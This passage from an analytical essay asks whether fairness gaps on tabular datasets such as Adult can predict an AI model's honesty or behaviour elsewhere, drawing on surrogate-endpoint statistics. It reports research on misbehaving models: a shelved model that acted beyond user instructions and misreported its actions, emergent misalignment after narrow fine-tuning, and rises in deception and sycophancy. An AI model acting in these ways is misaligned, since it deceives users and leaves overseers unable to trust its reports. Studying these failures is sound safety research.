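- make a small mistake early on and hide it in every later step.

The Adult test gives the model no target to reach, no forbidden file to open and nothing to conceal. A model could therefore give perfectly fair answers on the test and still commit any of the four failures elsewhere.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could act beyond a user's instructions and could fail to report accurately what it had done. Both problems require a task with several steps. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes monitoring entire tasks, including the model's written reasoning,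 and requiring an alignment evaluation before any internal use. A table of yes-or-no answers could not have replaced any of these checks.

A tester can learn somewhat more from a tabular task by asking the model for its reasons, then changing the fields to check whether those reasons were accurate. But Freedman and Toni's models often named the wrong field even though they had nothing to gain by doing so, so an inaccurate reason may only show that a model is poor at identifying what drove its decision. To call the reason dishonest, a tester would need evidence that the model could have given the true one.

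### Whether fairness comes with other good behaviour

A score that reflects only one value could still tell us about a model's other values if good values tended to occur together. Ghazaryan and Dönmez's study provides some evidence on this. They compared 24 models' scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models, with the same models' results on several social tests. RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and broad safety.

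| Compared with the RewardBench score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics | 0.80 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Size of the preference for one gender | −0.09 |

The first line favours the package view, since models that did well on the general benchmark also tended to recognise safe and moral answers. The last line goes against it, because the benchmark score did not predict how strongly a model preferred "he" or "she". The researchers measured that preference by giving the models sentences that were identical except for the pronoun and checking which version scored higher. With 24 models, though, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3 would fit the data.

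The figures for race and religion may not reflect a link between values either. They came largely from differences between model families and disappeared when the researchers compared models within the same family. One family may have both better benchmark scores and better behaviour on race because its developer started from a newer base model.

RewardBench is also a measure of general quality, so none of these correlations directly tests whether a fair model is good in other ways. The detailed results for five leading reward models provide a more direct comparison. Skywork-8B was the most accurate of the five on safety, at 92.2%, but had the most lopsided gender preference, giving the male version the higher score in about 73% of pairs. Eurus-RM-7B was the best at recognising which action follows a social norm, at 95.1%, but had the second most lopsided preference, this time for the female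 version. Five models are far too few to show that bias and good judgment are correlated, but someone using the gender test to choose a model with good moral judgment would have rejected both of these models.

Even two tests of gender bias gave different results. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between "he" and "she", but when it scored two endings to the same text, it rated the stereotypical one above the anti-stereotypical one about two times in three. Across 16 reward models, the correlation between the two tests was 0.38, which could be due to chance (p = 0.15). These results, and the weak agreement that Desai and colleagues found among safety benchmarks, make it hard to treat fairness as a single trait, let alone as a sign of honesty.

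### Emergent misalignment

The strongest support for the third premise comes from experiments that deliberately damage a model. In emergent misalignment, training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly on many others. Betley and co-workers discovered this in 2025 by training GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when asked questions unrelated to programming, the model recommended violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the end of humanity.

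Narrow training on other subjects has the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three copies of a model, each narrowly trained on medicine, finance or sport, gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts outside their subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a few directions in the model's activations that existed before the narrow training. Blocking those directions during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had no narrow training raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

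So narrow and broad misbehaviour can have a common cause. If a model's bias against women in loan decisions came from the same internal directions as its lying, its fairness score might be evidence of how honest it is.

Domingues and colleagues' own experiment offers a way to check how closely different kinds of misbehaviour move together. They trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, using only questions from outside the dataset's subject. Discrimination was one of the eight, measured with questions from BBQ, not with tables. They expressed each change as a share of the worst possible change:

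shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 77% is therefore a shift of 0.17 / 0.40, or 0.425. The table gives each model's average shift across the datasets. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

| Model | Discrimination | Dangerous content | Sycophancy | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.333 | 0.275 | 0.127 | 0.446 |
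| Qwen3-8B | 0.245 | 0.172 | 0.223 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.224 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 0.583 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.207 | 0.083 | 0.116 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.170 | 0.088 | 0.173 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

Calculated from these figures, the rank correlation of discrimination is 0.98 with dangerous content, 0.71 with sycophancy and 0.67 with deception. The estimates are rough because they come from only eight models, but all three correlations are strong. A developer that has just fine-tuned a model could reasonably treat a jump in its BBQ errors as a warning that something else has changed too.

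Still, the training affected some models more strongly than others, which would make any two kinds of misbehaviour rise together. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because the training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. A model that doesn't become more discriminatory may also still get worse in other ways. Gemma-4-31B barely changed on discrimination, but its deception shift was 0.425, a rise of between 13 and 23 percentage points from an already high rate.

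### Why a shared cause does not make the score predictive

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a control by Betley and co-workers that shows the difficulty. When they trained a model on the same insecure code but presented the code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Because this model and the original one learned from the same code, a test that looked only at their code might well score them alike, although only the original was broadly misaligned. A gap on Adult is ambiguous in the same way, since a model could produce it out of contempt for women or from wage statistics.

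Repairing one value doesn't necessarily repair the rest either. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a 2026 paper, training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of its answers that were misaligned from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Pushing the model's activations towards honesty then raised the honesty score to 79.4%. Somebody who judged the repaired model by that score alone would have thought it better than the original, but 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned.

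Behaviours that change together when a model is damaged may not vary together among ordinary models. A head injury can harm both memory and balance, but that doesn't mean that healthy people with poor memories tend to fall over. Likewise, training on thousands of bad examples may shift many behaviours at once. But ordinary models' fairness gaps on Adult differ mostly for other reasons, such as the model's knowledge or the answer format.

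Narrow training on bad examples can misalign a model's answers to some questions more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before this training could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The outcome therefore depends on the model's starting point as well as on the bad examples.

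### Experiments that would test the link

Two kinds of experiment would bear directly on the third premise. One would compare ordinary models. Researchers would measure each model's tabular gap on rows with equal base rates, then test its honesty and its respect for limits in tasks with several steps. They would also have to account for general ability, which could improve both results. If F is fairness, H is honesty and G is general ability, the correlation that remains after removing the influence of ability is

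(r_FH − r_FG × r_HG) / √((1 − r_FG²)(1 − r_HG²))

Suppose fairness and honesty correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.7 with ability. After controlling for ability, the correlation between fairness and honesty is (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.02, so a fairness score would add almost nothing to a prediction of honesty based on a general exam. On the Adult dataset, fairness tends to fall as knowledge rises, so ignoring ability could instead hide a real link.

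This experiment needs about 85 models to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Models from the same family add less information because they resemble one another.

In the other experiment, researchers would create the bias by training copies of one model on loan decisions that disadvantage women to different degrees. They would train other copies on fair decisions about the same applicants. They could also adapt a control from Betley and co-workers and train some copies on the biased decisions presented as exhibits for a course on discrimination law. Then they would test every copy for honesty and rule-breaking in work unrelated to lending. Zhang and colleagues' study is close to part of this design because it compares how well models learned a narrow dataset with how they behaved elsewhere.

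If the biased copies became less honest in proportion to their bias and the controls did not, biased lending and dishonesty would probably share a cause. A lender would then have good reason to recheck a model's honesty after fine-tuning it on skewed decisions. But the lender would still need the first experiment to infer anything about an ordinary model's honesty from its score on Adult.

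## What a good proxy must show

A trial of a blood pressure drug would need thousands of patients and several years to see enough strokes, but it can measure blood pressure within weeks. Medical researchers call blood pressure a surrogate endpoint when it stands in for strokes in this way, and they have spent about four decades working out what evidence a surrogate needs before anyone should trust it. A fairness gap on the Adult dataset is also a surrogate when a tester uses it to predict how a model will treat job applicants.

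### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* recounts, testing whether a treatment affects a valid surrogate is also a valid way of testing whether it affects the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists the conditions that researchers check in practice:

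1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. Once the analysis accounts for the surrogate, the treatment has no further significant effect on the true outcome.

The fourth condition is the demanding one. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome, it requires

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

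If blood pressure is a good proxy for stroke risk, two groups of patients who end a trial with the same blood pressure must have the same risk of stroke, even if only one group took the drug. If their risk differs, the drug affects stroke risk in a way that blood pressure doesn't capture.

A single trial can rarely settle this. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* attributes this mainly to low statistical power. Small trials also make the fourth condition too easy to pass, because almost any remaining effect will be statistically insignificant. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that Prentice's definition may have made researchers too pessimistic about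 surrogates.

The criteria are even harder to apply to language models, because the criteria require both measurements for the same person, and nobody in the Adult dataset also appears in a hiring test.

### The trial-level test

Buyse and Geert Molenberghs, with co-workers, had by then developed a test that avoids this problem by comparing whole trials. Each trial supplies two numbers: the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome. If the surrogate is good, trials with large effects on one will have large effects on the other. The usual summary is the share of the variance in the true effects that the surrogate effects explain:

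R² = Cov(Δproxy, Δtarget)² / (Var(Δproxy) × Var(Δtarget))

Here Δ is the change that a treatment causes. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, applied this approach to randomised trials that compared blood pressure drugs with a placebo or no treatment. They also asked about the surrogate threshold effect, which is the minimum amount a drug must lower blood pressure for us to predict that it will prevent strokes.

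For a language model, the treatment is a fix, such as a new instruction or a different set of solved examples. Suppose a company tries four fixes and measures how much each one reduces the gap between men and women, both on the Adult dataset and in hiring. The numbers are invented.

| Fix | Cut in the tabular gap | Cut in the hiring gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.00 |
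| D | 0.05 | 0.03 |

All four fixes improve the proxy, and none makes hiring worse, so the company might think the proxy is working. But the average cuts are 0.125 and 0.02. Multiplying each fix's two deviations from those averages and adding the products gives −0.0005. The squared deviations sum to 0.0125 for the table and 0.001 for hiring, so

R² = (−0.0005)² / (0.0125 × 0.001) = 0.02

Changes in the tabular gap explain only 2% of the variance in the hiring gap, and the slight correlation is negative. A company that chose the fix that worked best on the Adult dataset would pick A, which reduces the hiring gap only a quarter as much as B does.

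But four fixes are far too few to reject the proxy, because the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.97 to 0.95. The company has no evidence that it can use the proxy to choose between fixes, and it needs to test many more fixes to find out.

### Why correlation alone is not enough

The gaps could be strongly correlated across models even if the effects of fixes are not. This can happen when the gaps share a common cause, a problem that *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) discusses for medical data. For example, a careful developer may produce a model with small gaps on both Adult and hiring, but an instruction that closes the Adult gap may not affect the hiring gap.

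Even when a surrogate and an outcome usually improve together, a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome. Researchers call this the surrogate paradox. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure, which normally goes with fewer strokes, but cause more strokes in some other way. The paradox could occur here because a model can underestimate women's incomes and still favour women in hiring. An instruction that made the model rate every woman higher would then narrow the gap on Adult and widen the gap in hiring.

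Mixing different kinds of cases can also create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, constructs two classes of changes to an AI product. Within each class, effects on the proxy don't predict effects on the target. But one class has low average effects on both and the other has high ones, so pooling them gives an R² of 0.81. Schultzberg calls validating benchmarks across very different models the extreme case of this mistake. The agreement between BBQ and résumé screening had the same problem, since it came mostly from three weak Llama models.

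### The same test for language models

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a company can release a change to an AI product because an automated test improved, without first running a randomised experiment on users. The answer depends on whether effects on the test have predicted effects on users for similar changes in the past. It is not enough for the test to agree with human graders or to satisfy Prentice's condition. Schultzberg proves that the condition can hold within every experiment while effects on the proxy do not predict effects on the target, and that effects on the proxy can be predictive even when the condition fails.

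Measurement noise can make a good proxy look weak, just as it limits agreement between bias audits. Reliability here means the share of the variation in measured effects that is real, and the observed R² is roughly the true R² multiplied by the reliabilities of both measures. In Schultzberg's running example, the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, so a true R² of 0.6 looks like 0.24. Subtracting the known noise from the variances before calculating R² corrects for this.

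A weak result can come from the wrong proxy, even when the measurements are precise. Schultzberg used GPT-4o-mini to rate how clearly headlines told readers what they would get, then compared the ratings with clicks in 183 randomised experiments by the website Upworthy. Both measurements were fairly precise, but clarity and clicks are different things, and the corrected R² was only 0.023. Skipping an experiment would have required an improvement in clarity of at least 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline still needed a real test.

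A language model that grades the outputs can bias the results as well as add noise. Suppose a fix raises the share of good answers by 2 percentage points but also changes their style, and the grader misses slightly more of the good answers in the new style. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a 3-point drop in the grader's sensitivity (the share of good answers it recognizes) turns the real gain into an apparent loss of 0.25 points. More test questions would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. The company can guard against this by having people check a sample of answers from both before and after the fix.

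Meta has used a similar approach on ordinary business data. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the true outcome, customers' failure to pay, takes more than 60 days to observe, so Meta used a prediction of nonpayment as the proxy. Across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the proxy had an R² of 0.82 and gave the correct direction of the effect 23 times. (Meta altered the figures slightly for confidentiality.) The company accepted the proxy for deciding whether an effect was good or bad but not for estimating its size. The researchers rejected every candidate proxy in two of the six uses they describe.

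König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, set a stricter condition. They study how changes to a model's training affect its behaviour. For a change a, a target outcome y and a proxy outcome y′, they call the proxy valid only if

τ(a, y) = τ(a, y′)

where τ is the average effect of the change on a given model. Every fix in the example fails this condition. Fix D comes closest, with cuts of 0.05 and 0.03.

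A company can choose a fix without the effects on Adult and hiring being equal. If every fix did half as much for hiring as for Adult, the proxy would fail the equality condition but still predict each fix's effect on hiring perfectly. Equality does matter to anyone who reports the cut on Adult as the size of the benefit. König and colleagues also warn that effects found in small models may not hold in large ones, and that methods for estimating full benchmark scores from a few questions break down for the strongest models. Experiments on small open models therefore can't validate a proxy for frontier models.

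### How strong the link must be

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They want to measure how much AI helps people cause serious harm, but they can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they need safe tasks that predict results on dangerous ones. In the main text, they suggest, as an example, that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variance in similar tasks it was not fitted to. In the appendix, they recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is a much weaker standard, equivalent to explaining only about 6% of the variance.

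The table shows the practical effect of different values. The third column's figures hold if effects follow a bell curve centred on zero. The last column applies Schultzberg's rule for releasing or rejecting changes, using the same example values and allowing at most a 10% chance that any decision made on the proxy alone is wrong.

| R² | Correlation | Proxy and target move in the same direction | Decisions possible without a real test |
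|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.25 | 58% | fewer than 1 in a million |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 67% | 1.6% |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 78% | 19.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 90% | 43.3% |

With a correlation of 0.25, the proxy is barely better than chance at telling whether a fix helped. The lower standard may be defensible for weapons, where the alternative is no measurement, but it is hard to defend for fairness, because an employer can safely test a model on real résumés. For a tabular proxy, 0.25 works better as a minimum R², and 0.6 is a reasonable target for choosing between fixes. Even at 0.6, about four in five changes in Schultzberg's example would need a real test.

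### Nine criteria

A proxy needs more than trial-level evidence. After reviewing 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define the concept, measure only that concept, sample items properly, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the test's validity. Only 16% of the benchmarks reported statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

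The checklist covers how to build a test but doesn't ask whether fixes carry over. Combining it with the lessons from medicine gives nine criteria for a tabular proxy:

1. A named target. The tester states which decision the score should predict, who makes it and whom it affects. "Fairness" is too vague.
2. A shared mechanism. The tester can explain why the same feature of the model would produce both results, and can show that changing this feature changes both.
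3. The right concept. The score reflects unequal treatment more than knowledge, general ability or the answer format. Nearly half of the definitions that Bean and colleagues found were contested, so the tester also has to say which kind of fairness counts.
4. Stability under rewording. The conclusion survives a different prompt, field order or choice of solved examples.
5. Unseen data. The model has not met the records in training. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private for this purpose.
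6. Realistic base rates. The groups and outcomes occur about as often as they do in the target setting. When Meta studied scams on a messaging platform, 31.9% of the cases that experts had reviewed were scams, but the estimate for the whole platform was 3.0%. Proxies that looked good on the reviewed cases missed most scams in the wider population.
7. Agreement on rankings. Models that look fairer on the proxy also look fairer in the target setting.
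8. Agreement on the effects of fixes. Across many fixes, the change in the proxy predicts the change in the target.
9. Rechecking for new models. A company that trusts its proxy stops measuring the target for the changes it approves, so it won't notice if the link breaks. Schultzberg recommends sending a random share of those changes to a real test anyway.

The next table applies the criteria to Adult and COMPAS. A dash means the claim doesn't depend on the criterion, and "unknown" means nobody seems to have run the necessary test. A single verdict covers both datasets.

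| Criterion | Detection | Same use | Ranking | Mitigation | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named target | yes | partly | no | no | no |
| Shared mechanism | – | partly | unknown | Adult unknown, COMPAS partly | no |
| Right concept | partly | Adult partly, COMPAS no | no | Adult partly, COMPAS no | no |
| Stable under rewording | partly | no | unknown | unknown | no |
| Unseen data | – | Adult partly, COMPAS unknown | Adult partly, COMPAS unknown | Adult partly, COMPAS unknown | Adult partly, COMPAS unknown |
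| Realistic base rates | – | Adult partly, COMPAS no | Adult partly, COMPAS no | Adult partly, COMPAS no | – |
| Agreement on rankings | – | – | unknown | – | unknown |
| Agreement on fixes | – | – | – | unknown | unknown |
| Rechecked for new models | partly | unknown | unknown | unknown | no |

Detection does best because its target is the test itself. It rates only "partly" on measuring the right concept, because a gap between groups can come from accurate knowledge of a population. It also rates "partly" on new models, because the published results stop at models from 2025.

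The main weaknesses of the same-use claim are the age of the Adult dataset and the flaws in the COMPAS outcome column. A tester can fix much of this by replacing the table with recent local records. Only a test of the deployed prompt can solve the separate problem of rewording.

Adult gets a "no" on ranking for measuring the right concept because Desai and colleagues found its scores more closely tied to knowledge tests than to other bias tests. The "partly" for COMPAS under mitigation is based on only one fix, Hall and colleagues' fairness reward model. The disposition claim gets a "no" for shared mechanism because Gemini 2.5 Flash overrated men on Adult but favoured women as a recruiter.

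The unknowns matter most for ranking models and for mitigation. Better data can't resolve them, so someone has to run the models and mitigations on both the tabular dataset and the target task.

### A study that could settle the question

The study could use the opportunity gap on Adult as the proxy and three target tasks that are increasingly different from Adult: scoring recent loan applications, screening résumés for a named company that interviews few applicants, and drafting performance reviews from a manager's notes. Every record would appear in a male and a female version, and the target gap would be the difference in favourable decisions between them. For the reviews, people would have to check a sample of the grades with and without each fix. A parallel study could use COMPAS and race.

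The researchers should record the direction of each gap as well as its size, in both the proxy and the targets. Otherwise a fix that turned a bias against women into an equal bias against men would seem to have had no effect.

To test the ranking claim, researchers would run about 30 models without any fix. If the true correlation between proxy and target is 0.8, a sample of 30 gives an 80% chance that the lower end of the 95% interval will exceed 0.5. The researchers should exclude models that can't do the tasks, since small gaps in those models mean little. They would also need to adjust for general ability. Running 30 models is ambitious but realistic, as Desai and colleagues ran 53.

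To test the mitigation claim, the researchers would choose six of the models, from different developers, and try the same fixes on each. All the fixes should be changes to the prompt, such as instructions against bias, different solved examples, or a request for reasons before the answer. Fixes that change the model itself belong in a separate analysis, because pooling the two kinds could create a false link. The researchers should also exclude any fix that closes a gap by making the model give everyone the same answer.

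The number of fixes needed depends on how noisy the measurements are. Suppose the true R² is 0.6 and the researchers want an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 0.25 in a given model. With perfect measurement, they need about 37 fixes. They need about 60 if both reliabilities are 0.9, and about 90 if both are 0.8. Trying the same 60 fixes on six models doesn't give 360 independent results, so each model needs its own analysis.

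A reliability of 0.9 requires precise measurement of small effects. If the fixes' true effects on the target gap have a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error of each measured effect has to be about 0.01. The change that a fix makes to the male–female comparison varies from record to record, and if its standard deviation is 0.5, the number of records needed is

n = (0.5 / 0.01)² = 2,500

Each target task then needs 2,500 × 2 × (30 + 6 × 60) = 1.95 million answers. If each prompt is 1,500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and a million tokens cost $2, the prompts for each task cost about $6,000. The strongest models cost more, and human checks and access to real loan records would probably be the larger expense.

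The researchers should publish their pass marks before they start:

- The proxy passes for mitigation on a target if the lower limit for the noise-corrected R² exceeds 0.25 and larger cuts on Adult go with larger cuts in the target in all six models.
- It fails if the upper limit is below 0.25. With 60 fixes and no true relationship, the upper limit for the correlation would typically be about 0.28, an R² of 0.08, so the study could reject a useless proxy.
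- It passes for ranking if the lower limit for the correlation across models exceeds 0.5 after the adjustment for ability.
- Any other result leaves the question open.

After fitting the relationship, the researchers should predict the effects of all 60 fixes on two models released later, and only then run the target tasks. A proxy that passed on the first six models but failed on these two would not help a company choose fixes for its next model.

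Sixty fixes would be enough to judge the proxy but too few to let it approve changes automatically. Schultzberg's simulations assumed a true R² of 0.6 and a 5% limit on harmful approvals. One in five rules based on 100 past changes broke that limit, and 6% of those based on 400 still did.

Adult has a fair chance of being a good proxy for loan scoring, where the model does nearly the same task. It will probably fail as a proxy for résumé screening, because bias there often runs in the opposite direction. Performance reviews are the hardest to predict, because nobody seems to have compared how fixes for bias affect answers about tabular data with how they affect open-ended writing.
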